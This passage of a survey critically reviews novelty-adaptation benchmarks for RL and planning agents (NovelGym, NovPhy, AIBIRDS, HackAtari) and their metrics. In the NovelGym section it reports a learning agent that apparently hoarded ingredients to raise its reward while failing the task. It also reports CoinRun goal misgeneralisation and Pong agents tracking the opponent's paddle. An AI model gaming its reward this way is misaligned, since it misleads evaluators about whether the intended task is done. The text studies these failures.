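Goel, Tatiya and colleagues first tested a planning agent, which has an explicit description of what each action requires and does, and computes a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. It played ten episodes of each task, with the change in place from the sixth. It completed every episode and reported every novelty. Fences raised the total cost of its actions by 16% to 82%, depending on the task.

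The axe, which was supposed to help, lowered the cost by about 1% in three tasks and not at all in the fourth. This is partly because the axe could save little work. In the simpler bow task, which requires three sticks and three pieces of string, it lets the agent collect four objects instead of six, but the agent has to fetch the axe first. But in some episodes the agent detected the axe and still didn't use it. Even the 1% may be noise, because in one of the pogo stick tasks the cost fell by 3% with the springs, which were useless.

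They then tested a learning agent, again trained with PPO, on the simpler bow task. It succeeded in 92% of episodes before any change. The changes came after 2 million steps of training, and the agent then trained for another 2 million.

| Change | Success rate after further training |
|---|---|
| The effects of the agent's actions are shuffled | 80% |
| Breaking an object yields two instead of one | 29% |
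| The walls are deadly | 0% |

The 80% is an average over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Eight perfect trials and two complete failures would give the same figures. The trials were not equally hard, because the shuffle was random and sometimes swapped only two of the agent's five actions.

The 29% result is stranger, because doubling the yield makes the task easier. The agent's success rate fell sharply while its total reward went up, so a tester who looked only at the reward would have recorded an improvement. The agent earned 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for completing the task, and Goel, Tatiya and colleagues suspect that it hoarded ingredients instead of making the bow. If so, it did adapt to the change, but in a way that raised its reward without completing the intended task.

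The planning agent and the learning agent faced no changes in common, so we can't use these results to judge which kind of agent copes better. The 0% is also hard to interpret because no other agent faced the deadly walls.

### NovelGym's four phases

In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave several agents the same task and the same changes. The task is to follow a simplified 13-step recipe for a pogo stick, which includes a trade with another character. A tester defines a novelty in a configuration file that overrides parts of the original one. This file is enough to divide the room in two, but setting the crafting table on fire also requires some new code.

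The test has four phases.

1. **Initial training.** The agent learns the unchanged task, or receives a description of it, until it can do it reliably.
2. **Novelty injection.** The tester changes the environment and measures the agent's performance before it has learned anything new.
3. **Adaptation.** The agent practises in the changed environment.
4. **Post-adaptation evaluation.** The tester measures the agent again once its performance has levelled off or its time has run out.

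The following invented figures show what might happen when a fence goes up around the trees.

| Training steps after the change | Success rate | Average steps to complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 105 |
| 24,000 | 0.65 | 150 |
| 48,000 | 0.85 | 140 |
| 72,000 | 0.96 | 130 |
| 96,000 | 0.96 | 130 |

NovelGym takes five measures from such a curve:

- **Pre-novelty performance** is the success rate at the end of initial training, here 1.00.
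- **Novelty impact** is the immediate fall in the success rate, $1.00 - 0.40 = 0.60$.
- **Time to adapt** is the training needed before performance levels off, here 72,000 steps.
- **Asymptotic adaptation performance** is the success rate after that, 0.96.
- **Post-adaptation efficiency** is the time the task took before the change minus the time it takes after adaptation, $\Delta t = 100 - 130 = -30$.

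Only the last measure, $\Delta t$, can show that an agent missed a better route. If the tester adds something useful and the agent ignores it, the agent looks perfect on the other measures: the success rate stays at 1.00, the novelty impact is zero, and the time to adapt is as short as the procedure allows. But $\Delta t$ is zero when it could have been positive.

### Planning and learning on the same changes

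Goel, Wei and colleagues compared a learning agent with a hybrid agent. The learning agent trained on the original task with PPO for 4 million steps, then continued training after the change. The hybrid agent started with a planner and a written description of the task. When one of its planned actions failed, it used PPO to learn a way past the obstacle, and went back to planning as soon as it reached a situation the planner could handle. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

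| Change | Agent | Immediate fall in success | Training steps to adapt | Extra time per task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | Hybrid | 69 points | 68,160 | 117 |
| | Learning | 100 points | 114,240 | 63 |
| Trader deals only from two squares away | Hybrid | 50 points | 96,480 | 123 |
| | Learning | 94 points | 350,880 | 89 |
| Fence around trees | Hybrid | 41 points | 66,400 | 169 |
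| | Learning | 100 points | 701,760 | 91 |
| Crafting table on fire | Hybrid | 100 points | 252,000 | 143 |
| | Learning | 100 points | 127,200 | 103 |

All the agents eventually succeeded in at least 92% of episodes. The published values in the last column have the opposite sign from those the formula gives. Goel, Wei and colleagues mark lower values as better, which makes sense only if a positive value means the agent became slower.

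The hybrid agent adapted faster to three of the four changes, and to the fence more than ten times faster. Its design would lead us to expect this, since a fence invalidates one part of the plan, and the hybrid agent relearns that part and keeps the rest. Goel, Wei and colleagues write that hybrid agents adapted faster to every novelty, but in their own figures the plain learning agent needed about half as many steps as the hybrid agent to adapt to the fire. With ICM added, the learning agent needed 372,960 steps for the fire, so which agent adapted faster there depends on the version of the learning agent. ICM sped up the learning agent on only one of the four changes, and the hybrid agent on none.

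The hybrid agent also ended up with the slower solution in all four cases. A tester who cares about quick recovery would choose the hybrid agent, while one who expects the new conditions to last might prefer the learning agent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a person gave the hybrid agent its knowledge of the original task, while the learning agent had to learn it.

Neither kind adapted quickly by the standards of open-world learning. An episode in NovelGym lasts at most 400 steps, so the best result in the table, 66,400 steps, took at least 166 episodes. Goel, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that robots rarely get that much practice.

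### The chest

The fifth change was beneficial. It added a chest to the room containing everything needed for the pogo stick. An agent could now finish in about 4 actions instead of 13, by walking to the chest, emptying it, walking to the crafting table and crafting. The change was also partly revealed to the agent, because an "approach plastic chest" action appeared in its list of options.

The hybrid agent ignored the chest because it starts learning only when an action fails, and none did. Goel, Wei and colleagues left its results blank because, they said, the chest "is not a novelty" for this agent. That seems to conflict with their own definition, under which something is novel to an agent that has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it knows. In the terms of Boult and colleagues, the chest was an ignored novelty. Reporting a perfect success rate and a $\Delta t$ of zero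 would have been more informative, because the blanks leave out the only case in which the hybrid agent's design was clearly a weakness.

Goel, Wei and colleagues say the learning agents adapted to the chest, but the agents became only 3 to 3.5 steps faster on average, when the chest could have saved about nine actions. They may have used the chest occasionally, or they may have become quicker through further practice. A control agent that kept training in the unchanged room would have shown how much practice alone helped. The reward also gave the agents little incentive to use the chest. It was 1,000 points for the pogo stick minus one for each step, so if each action takes one step, the old solution earns about 987 points and the chest about 996, a difference of less than 1%.

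The chest is the only beneficial novelty among the 12 in NovelGym. Eight of the others are detrimental and three are nuisances, so an agent's failure to ever notice improvements would barely affect its average over the whole set.

### Adding a language model

More recent work still combines planning and learning but tries to make the learning faster. Lorang (2026), in *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly*, writes that hybrid agents often need too much experience, adapt slowly and suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill destroys an old one. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) tested a hybrid agent on robotic manipulation with several novelties injected in sequence, and reports that it learned faster than earlier hybrids. A sequence of novelties is closer to a test of antifragility than the standard trial is.

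Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, use a language model to help robots deal with unfamiliar objects. A planner can't use an object if its description of the world contains no action for it. The language model uses its general knowledge to propose the missing action, and the planner makes a plan that includes it. The language model then writes a reward function, which reinforcement learning uses to teach the robot the movement. Lu and colleagues report that in simulated robotic tasks, their method outperforms earlier ones at both identifying and learning missing actions.

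General knowledge should help most when a change follows the conventions of the ordinary world. A language model will have learned from its training text that axes cut down trees, so a tree that suddenly needs an axe is barely new to it. That knowledge doesn't prepare it for a blue key that now opens the yellow door, and expecting the colours to match could even mislead it. To measure how much of an improvement comes from adapting rather than from prior knowledge, a tester could pair each conventional change with an arbitrary one, such as a tree that can be cut only by an agent holding a bucket.

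The language model also doesn't solve the problem seen with the chest. Lu and colleagues address the case in which a robot cannot find a plan, but an agent with a working plan needs some other reason to check whether a new object offers a better one.

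## Angry Birds with changed physics and paired tasks

In Angry Birds, players launch birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs that shelter among blocks of wood, ice and stone. Choosing the right object and order of actions is enough in a grid world, but an Angry Birds agent can choose the right object and still miss, because the shot also depends on gravity, friction and momentum. Gamage and colleagues built NovPhy, which changes such conditions, on Science Birds, an open-source copy of the game. NovPhy pairs each type of changed task with an unchanged one that has a different solution, so an agent shouldn't be able to keep succeeding by reusing the old solution.

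Xue (2024), one of NovPhy's designers, explains in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments* that a tester has to distinguish an agent that adapts poorly from one that can't do the basic task, and adaptation from luck. The paired tasks are meant to make these distinctions possible, but they succeed only in part, because the two tasks in a pair differ in more than the novelty.

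### Eight changes in five scenarios

Each task is one level of the game, and an agent passes it by destroying every pig with the birds provided. The agent can request a screenshot or a list of the visible objects with their outlines and colours, but neither gives the objects' mass or friction. It chooses only the release point for each bird. Gamage and colleagues supply a trajectory planner, software that calculates the release point needed to hit a chosen target. The planner assumes the game's normal conditions, which explains the most striking results described later.

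The tasks cover five physical scenarios, in which the agent has to destroy its targets with a single force, destroy them with several forces, roll a round object to a target, make an object fall on a target, or slide a non-round object. Gamage and colleagues designed one novelty for each level of SAIL-ON's hierarchy.

| Level | What changes in NovPhy |
|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour, pink |
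| Agents | A fan blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | An updraught that was already in the game pushes harder |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic: they repel each other and attract other objects |
| Relations | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| Environment | Gravity pulls upward |
| Goals | The updraught pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies and pushes objects to the right |

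Some of these novelties fit their labels only loosely. Gamage and colleagues count the updraught as an external agent whose goal is to push things up, so they classify reversing it as a change of goal. For the player, though, it is just a force that now points the other way, so a good score on this novelty wouldn't suggest that an agent can cope with an opponent who adopts a new goal.

Eight novelties in five scenarios give 40 combinations. For each combination, Gamage and colleagues designed a changed template by hand, then made the unchanged template by removing the novelty and adjusting the level until it was solvable. A generator turns each template into many tasks by moving the objects and adding distracting ones, while keeping the template's solution valid.

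In the rolling scenario with the fan, a round object has to reach a pig, and only the fan can carry it far enough. The unchanged partner task has no fan, and its layout lets the object reach the pig without one. With inverted gravity, loose objects press up against platforms that stop them from flying away, and a round object can roll up a ramp to its target.

### Two rules for a pair

The first design rule is that no solution may avoid the novelty. Gamage and colleagues give the example of a bowling lane that becomes slippery, where the player can't reach the pins without rolling the ball over it. To enforce the rule, they divide each solution into an initial phase (the immediate impact of the agent's action), a middle phase (what follows from it) and a final phase (the interactions that complete the task). Every novelty must affect at least one phase. The fan always affects the middle phase,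 while inverted gravity and the moved slingshot affect both the initial and middle phases in all five scenarios.

This rule excludes cases like the harmless lava in NovGrid. The price is that NovPhy can't measure whether agents notice optional improvements.

The second rule is that the solution path must differ between the two templates. A solution path is the sequence of physical interactions, including the objects involved, that leads from the agent's action to the solved task. This rule is meant to stop an agent from doing well without changing its behavior, as the CartPole agent did.

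The definition is looser than it sounds because it counts the objects involved, so rolling a pink block instead of an ordinary one is a new solution path even if the agent chooses its shot in exactly the same way. One agent that learned nothing after the change still passed about 65% of the tasks with the pink objects, so success on this novelty, at least, did not require much adaptation.

### Measuring detection

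NovPhy uses the standard trial, and its two measures of detection come from Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. As in the Monopoly evaluations, a correctly detected trial has a report after the change and no false alarm before it. If $T$ is the set of all trials and $C$ the set of correctly detected ones, the share of correctly detected trials is

$$\text{CDT} = \frac{|C|}{|T|}.$$

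The detection delay is the average number of changed tasks the agent needs before it reports the novelty, counting the one on which it does so:

$$\text{DD} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} d_t.$$

The best value for both measures is 1. Pinto and colleagues prefer them to ordinary accuracy, which can hide false alarms. One of their agents reported the novelty too early in 16% of trials but still averaged 93% accuracy, because each trial had far more changed tasks than unchanged ones.

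They also say that their measures are independent of how many tasks come before and after the change. This isn't true of an agent that guesses. Suppose an agent picks one task of each trial at random and reports a novelty there. NovPhy's trials for agents have 1 to 40 unchanged tasks followed by 40 changed ones. If each number of unchanged tasks is equally likely, the guess falls after the change with a probability of

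$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{n=1}^{40}\frac{40}{n+40} \approx 0.69.$$

An agent can therefore reach a detection rate of 69% by guessing. The delay distinguishes a guesser, which would take about 20 changed tasks on average to report the change, from a good detector, which would take only one or two.

### Measuring recovery

To measure recovery, let $p_i$ be the share of trials in which the agent passes the $i$-th changed task, and let $n$ be the number of changed tasks in a trial. Asymptotic performance is the average pass rate over the last $m$ tasks, when the agent has had time to adapt. The area under the success curve is the average pass rate over all $n$ tasks, so it also reflects how quickly the agent adapted.

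$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{AUS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

For example, suppose an agent's pass rates on ten changed tasks are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, followed by five of 0.8. The area is

$$\text{AUS} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.52,$$

and the asymptotic performance over the last five tasks is 0.8. Another agent that passed 52% of tasks from the first to the last would have the same area but an asymptotic performance of only 0.52. The first agent recovered well after a slow start, while the second never improved.

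Both measures depend on the length of the trial, even when the agent learns in exactly the same way. If the first agent kept passing 80% of tasks until the fortieth, its area would rise to 0.73. If the trial stopped after four tasks, its area would be 0.15 and its asymptotic performance over the last two tasks would be 0.3.

### People, agents and a fixed planner

Gamage and colleagues tested 47 people aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced players. Each person played ten trials, and each trial had one to four unchanged tasks followed by four changed ones. On average, about 12 people played each combination. The agents played 40 trials per combination, each with 40 changed tasks.

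There were 11 agents. Three followed strategies that their developers had written by hand for an annual Angry Birds competition, and one shot at random. Another searched for a combination of target, trajectory and delay that worked, and reused it until it failed. The other six were versions of two reinforcement learning agents, which first trained on the unchanged template:

- DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring.
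- The relational agent adds a component that represents relations between objects.

Each agent had an "offline" version that stopped learning after training, an "online" version that kept training its network after the change, and an "adapt" version that used a method called NAPPING.

*Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) presents NAPPING, a method that changes an agent's behaviour only where it no longer works. The agent's network already converts each situation into a point in an abstract space, where similar situations should lie close together. A simple function scores the outcome of each action. Where the old behaviour scores badly, NAPPING creates a region around that point, containing everything closer to it than to the centre of any other region, and learns a replacement action for the whole region. Xue and colleagues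 compare this to a driver with weakened brakes, who learns to brake earlier behind slow cars without having to relearn anything about cars in the opposite lane.

The following figures show asymptotic performance, averaged over the five scenarios. This is performance on the changed tasks, measured over the last two of four for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents.

| Change | People | DQN offline | DQN online | DQN with NAPPING | Relational with NAPPING |
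|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink objects | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Fan | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% | 67% |
| Stronger updraught | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% | 63% |
| Magnetic wood | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 72% |
| Slingshot on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted gravity | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Updraught reversed | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% | 54% |
| Storm | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 20% |

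The best evidence of adaptation comes from comparing DQN offline with DQN using NAPPING, because both agents had the same training and faced the same changed tasks. NAPPING raised the pass rate by 67 percentage points with the fan and by 65 with the magnetic wood. Retraining the whole network helped much less, presumably because 40 tasks are far too few to retrain it.

NAPPING made practically no difference when gravity was inverted or the slingshot was moved. Gamage and colleagues trace both failures to the trajectory planner. The agents with NAPPING still use it to aim, and it still computes paths for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. NAPPING only replaces one of the agent's actions with another, so it can't fix the software that turns those actions into shots. The random agent, which doesn't need a planner, had the highest score of any agent with inverted gravity, though it passed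 only 3% of the tasks.

People found these two changes among the easiest. They had the most trouble with the magnetic wood, which the agents with NAPPING handled better than any other change except the pink objects. Gamage and colleagues attribute people's lower scores on the magnetic wood tasks to the precise shots they require. The eight changes would therefore rank very differently by difficulty for people and for these agents.

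The zeros are a fair result for the complete agents, since a robot with an unalterable aiming system would also fail if its aim went wrong. But they are weak evidence about NAPPING as a learning method, because none of the actions available to it would have worked. They also lower the averages. DQN with NAPPING has an average asymptotic performance of 44% over all eight changes, but 58% without these two. A tester interested in the learning method could give every agent a corrected planner, or no planner at all.

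Because the planner was fixed, the zeros also can't show whether the network had learned a shortcut. While the slingshot stood on the left, "shoot to the right" and "shoot towards the pigs" were the same rule in practice. Moving the slingshot separates the two rules and might otherwise have been a good test, since an agent that still fired to the right would have learned the wrong one.

The poor results with the storm may be due to how NAPPING scores actions, since the planner doesn't explain them. In the rolling version, the agent has to use its first bird to start the storm, and then use the wind to help the second shot. NAPPING scores each action by the state that immediately follows, so its scoring may not have favoured a shot that achieves nothing by itself. NAPPING also helped little in tasks that require several forces, where DQN's pass rate was 11% with it and 7% without it, compared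 with 87% for people.

### What else differs within a pair

A level designed to need a fan would usually be impossible without one, so Gamage and colleagues also adjust the level when they remove the fan to create the unchanged task. As a result, the agent encounters a new force, a new layout and a new solution at the same time when the task switches. Any of these could explain the offline DQN's 6% pass rate with the fan.

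The layout probably matters. Gamage and colleagues considered training agents on one unchanged template and testing them on another from the same scenario, before and after the change, but decided against it because earlier work had shown that learning agents struggle to generalise that broadly. However, agents that switch from an unchanged template to a changed one also switch to a different template, so some of the fall in performance might have occurred without any novelty.

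A control trial could measure how much of the drop in pass rate comes from switching templates rather than from the fan. Halfway through, the tester would switch to a second template from the same scenario, with its own layout and solution but normal physics. If an agent's pass rate fell as far as it does with the fan, the fan would not be the main problem. Training another agent of the same type on the changed template from the start would show how hard those tasks are when nothing about them is unexpected. People's high scores show that the changed tasks can be solved, but the tasks may still be harder for a neural network than the unchanged ones.

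The extra differences matter most for the pink objects, which are the closest NovPhy comes to a correlate change because they differ from existing objects only in colour. If nothing else in the level had changed, a fall in the offline agents' scores would have been evidence that they relied on colour. But the layout changed too, so they might have failed because of that. The other changes, apart perhaps from the moved slingshot, are mechanism changes, so failure after them wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut even if the layouts matched.

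The adaptation gap is also hard to obtain because Gamage and colleagues plot pass rates before and after the change as curves, but list only the scores after it in their tables.

### Noticing the change and being told about it

NovPhy's agents could detect a novelty just by monitoring their success, but those that had to rely on this method did badly. Averaged over the eight changes, the competition agents Datalab and Eagle's Wing each detected novelty correctly in about 45% of trials. Pig Shooter, which only aims directly at pigs, did so in 15%, and the random agent in 28%. All are below the 69% that one random guess per trial would achieve. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Gamage and colleagues tried several settings of the detection software for each agent and reported the one that worked best.

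The detection software looks for a shift in the pass rate to check whether an agent's usual solution still works. This is an easy way to detect a novelty, but only if the agent was passing tasks before the change. Pig Shooter usually gets the same result before and after the change, so there is little shift to find. The random agent's few successes and its alarms both come by chance.

People detected 96% of changes correctly, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks. They could rely on what they saw as well as on their results, since pink pigs and fans are visible before anyone shoots. They took slightly longer to report the magnetism and the altered updraught, which are not visible beforehand. An agent could also fire a bird just to find out how objects behave. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021), which also uses Angry Birds, the whole task is to shoot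 at objects to see whether anything has changed. Gamage and colleagues suggest that separate detection trials could use the same solution path before and after the change, so that falling success would not reveal the novelty, but they did not include such trials.

The seven learning agents, including the one that searches for a working combination, were told when the novelty appeared. Their recovery scores therefore exclude the time they would otherwise have needed to detect it. Suppose the agent in the worked example needed five extra tasks to notice the change and failed them all. Over 40 tasks, its area under the success curve would fall from 0.73 to 0.63, but its asymptotic performance over the last 20 tasks would stay at 0.8. Agents that learn quickly but rarely notice changes would benefit most from being told about them.

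The comparison with people is uneven. DQN with NAPPING reached 75% with the magnetic wood, against 69% for people, but the people had only four changed tasks. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that the agents hadn't caught up with people after the same number of tasks. On the other hand, people can't be reset after each trial as agents can. Each participant played ten trials with only eight novelties, so everyone met at least one novelty more than once, in different scenarios. Participants also had to say after every task whether they had noticed something new, which must have encouraged them to look for it.

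SAIL-ON found that performance didn't directly depend on detection, but the human results make it plausible that noticing a change matters more when the right response is further from the old one. When the stronger updraught affected a single shot, which needed only a slightly different angle, people who failed to notice it didn't perform significantly differently from the others. In the rolling scenario with the reversed updraught, which requires a very different shot, people who missed the change did significantly worse. This evidence is thin, because there were only about a dozen people per combination and few of them missed a change.

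### The AIBIRDS novelty track

NovPhy grew out of an earlier testbed. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes this version of the game, in which testers can decide exactly what changes and when. The testbed came with 12 sample novelties, such as bouncier birds, tougher wood and a screen rotated by 180 degrees. AIBIRDS, the annual Angry Birds competition for AI agents, used it in 2021 for a new novelty track with six novelties that the teams hadn't seen. Each trial had up to ten unchanged games and then 40 changed ones. Agents earned points only for games in which they destroyed every pig.

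| Team | Trials correctly detected | Changed games needed to detect | Points in changed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 49.7 million |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 41.2 million |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 37.8 million |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 36.2 million |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 28.4 million |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 19.5 million |

OpenMIND won the detection prize, which was based on both accuracy and speed, but came fifth on points. BamBirds hardly ever detected a novelty correctly, yet it scored more points than OpenMIND. BamBirds had won the standard competition in 2019, so it may have been better at Angry Birds.

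Two of the six novelties changed only appearances, by turning the pigs red or swapping colour channels in the image. These could have exposed agents that relied on colour, but the published results combine the red pigs with a more powerful slingshot, and the swapped colours with an upside-down game, so neither has a separate score.

Total points can't separate adaptation from general skill, or from the effect of a change that makes the game easier or harder for everyone. Pinto and colleagues address this by comparing an agent with a baseline on the same changed tasks. If $P$ is the average score near the end of the trial, their measure is

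$$\text{ANRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, after}} + P_{\text{agent, after}}},$$

averaged over trials. A value of 0.5 means that the agent did no better than the baseline, for which they took the average of three older competition agents.

They contrast this with a measure that, like the one for Monopoly, compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it. The two measures can give very different results. On this second measure, 0.5 again means that the agent and the baseline did equally well. After a change that made the game harder, one of their agents scored only 0.12 and seemed to have failed. But it scored 0.74 when the baseline played the same changed levels, so it was coping far better than an ordinary competent player. After a change that made the game easier, the same agent scored 0.54 against the baseline's earlier performance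 but only 0.51 on the same levels, so most of its apparent improvement came from the easier game.

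## Atari games altered to expose shortcuts

Pinto and colleagues allowed for a novelty's effect on difficulty by comparing agents with a baseline. Another way is to choose changes that make the game easier. If an agent then does worse, added difficulty can't be the reason, and it becomes more likely that the agent was relying on something other than what wins the game.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Atari 2600 games, the most widely used test of reinforcement learning agents. They gave trained agents versions of their games with static obstacles, passive opponents or repainted objects. Most of the agents' scores collapsed, while most people's scores rose. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is good in Pong but weaker in several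 other games, where lower scores have other plausible explanations.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known earlier experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

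Counting coins is a poor way to detect goal misgeneralisation, because an agent may pick up a coin that happens to lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would hit an invisible coin, to allow for such accidents. They also made the end wall permeable to test which wrong goal the agent had learned, since "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training levels equally well. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "move right".

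Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved performance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

### Changing a game through its memory

Atari games are harder to alter because their source code isn't public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters them by editing the game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing zero to these cells turns every car black. Other changes take more investigation. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, and the game immediately overwrites anything a tester puts in one of them. HackAtari started with 50 variations of 16 games and had more than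 224 by 2025.

In the first experiments, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on both versions. They also trained new PPO agents on the altered games. At least three people played each game after practising only on the original.

| Change | PPO, original game | Same agent, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
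|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway: cars move at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway: cars have one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite: ice floes don't move | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
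| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong: opponent often stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

In seven of the nine cases, agents trained on the altered game came close to the original score or beat it. Those altered games were therefore learnable, and the lower scores of the agents trained on the original games reflect what they had learned there. In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, the agents trained on the altered games also scored zero, so the original agents' drop to zero must have another explanation.

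### Does the Pong agent watch the ball?

Pong is the clearest example of a shortcut. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, ranging from −21 to 21. Trained agents reportedly follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the shortcut in Pong by building agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and relations between them, such as the distance between two paddles. It learns with a small neural network, which the researchers then convert into a decision tree. The tree for Pong chose moves based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

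This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to track than the ball.

Ordinary deep agents have no readable decision tree, so Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues tested them by altering the game. The researchers first hid the opponent, which kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. This result is inconclusive for the deep agents, because a screen with a missing paddle is also unfamiliar to them.

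The "lazy enemy" variation avoids this problem. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent hits it back. Every object looks the same as before, and an agent that watches the ball can go on playing as it always did, so for such an agent this is a correlate change. It probably also makes the opponent easier to beat. Blüml and colleagues report these scores:

| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
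|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

C51 is a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average. IMPALA trains an agent on many copies of a game at once, and is used here with a more complex network. The object masks remove the background, leaving only the objects in the agent's input.

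DQN and PPO each lost 33 or 34 of the 42 points between the worst and best possible scores. New PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent had reached 18.1 in the earlier study, so the altered game isn't harder to learn. These results are difficult to explain unless the agents depended heavily on the opponent's paddle.

The deep agents may use the ball a little as well as the opponent's paddle, since they beat random play by about 6 points. But an agent that only followed the opponent's motionless paddle might also beat random play, because it would return any ball that came straight across. To find out how much an agent uses each cue, a tester could record where it moves its paddle when the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

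The claim also doesn't hold for every agent. IMPALA lost only 3 points, which is within measurement uncertainty. PPO with object masks lost 6, although it could see the opponent too. Blüml and colleagues trained the masked agents for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the others, but shorter training doesn't explain the difference, since the PPO agents in the earlier study trained for 10 million frames and still fell to −12.6.

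Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues fixed the SCoBots by removing the opponent from their list of objects and retraining them. The retrained agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so knowing the opponent's position wasn't necessary for playing well.

Maps of which parts of the screen affect an agent's decisions would not have revealed the shortcut. In the maps that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made for their deep agents, the ball and both paddles mattered, which suggests sensible play. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a different Pong agent and found that, as the ball approached, it attended to little besides its own paddle. The paper's explanation was that the ball and the opponent moved predictably enough for the agent to exploit the pattern. Such maps show where an agent's information comes from but not how the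 agent uses it, so they can't replace a test that separates the ball from the opponent.

### Thirty-two variations and 128 people

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to 32 variations of 17 games. They tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels, including DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA. They also tested several object-centric agents, which receive object masks or lists of objects. All the agents had trained only on the original games, and each played 30 episodes of each version without further learning.

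To compare games with different scoring systems, they used a normalised score, where $A$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of random play and $H$ is that of an expert human:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A-R}{|H-R|}$$

A value of 1 means the agent plays as well as the expert. Blüml and colleagues averaged the scores across the variations of each game, then took the mean of the middle half of the results so that a few extreme scores wouldn't dominate.

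Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. The SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20%. IMPALA stayed above expert level on average but lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played.

IMPALA's average can stay high because its successes are so far above human level. For example, it scored 94 in normal Boxing. It still scored 94 when the boxers swapped positions, but only −3 when its boxer was turned red. Its average across the two changes, about 45, is almost four times the expert's 12, even though it failed completely on one of them.

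It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues say that changing an agent's architecture matters more than changing its learning algorithm. But their paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used the standard network or one like IMPALA's. If they used one like IMPALA's, the network alone can't explain the difference.

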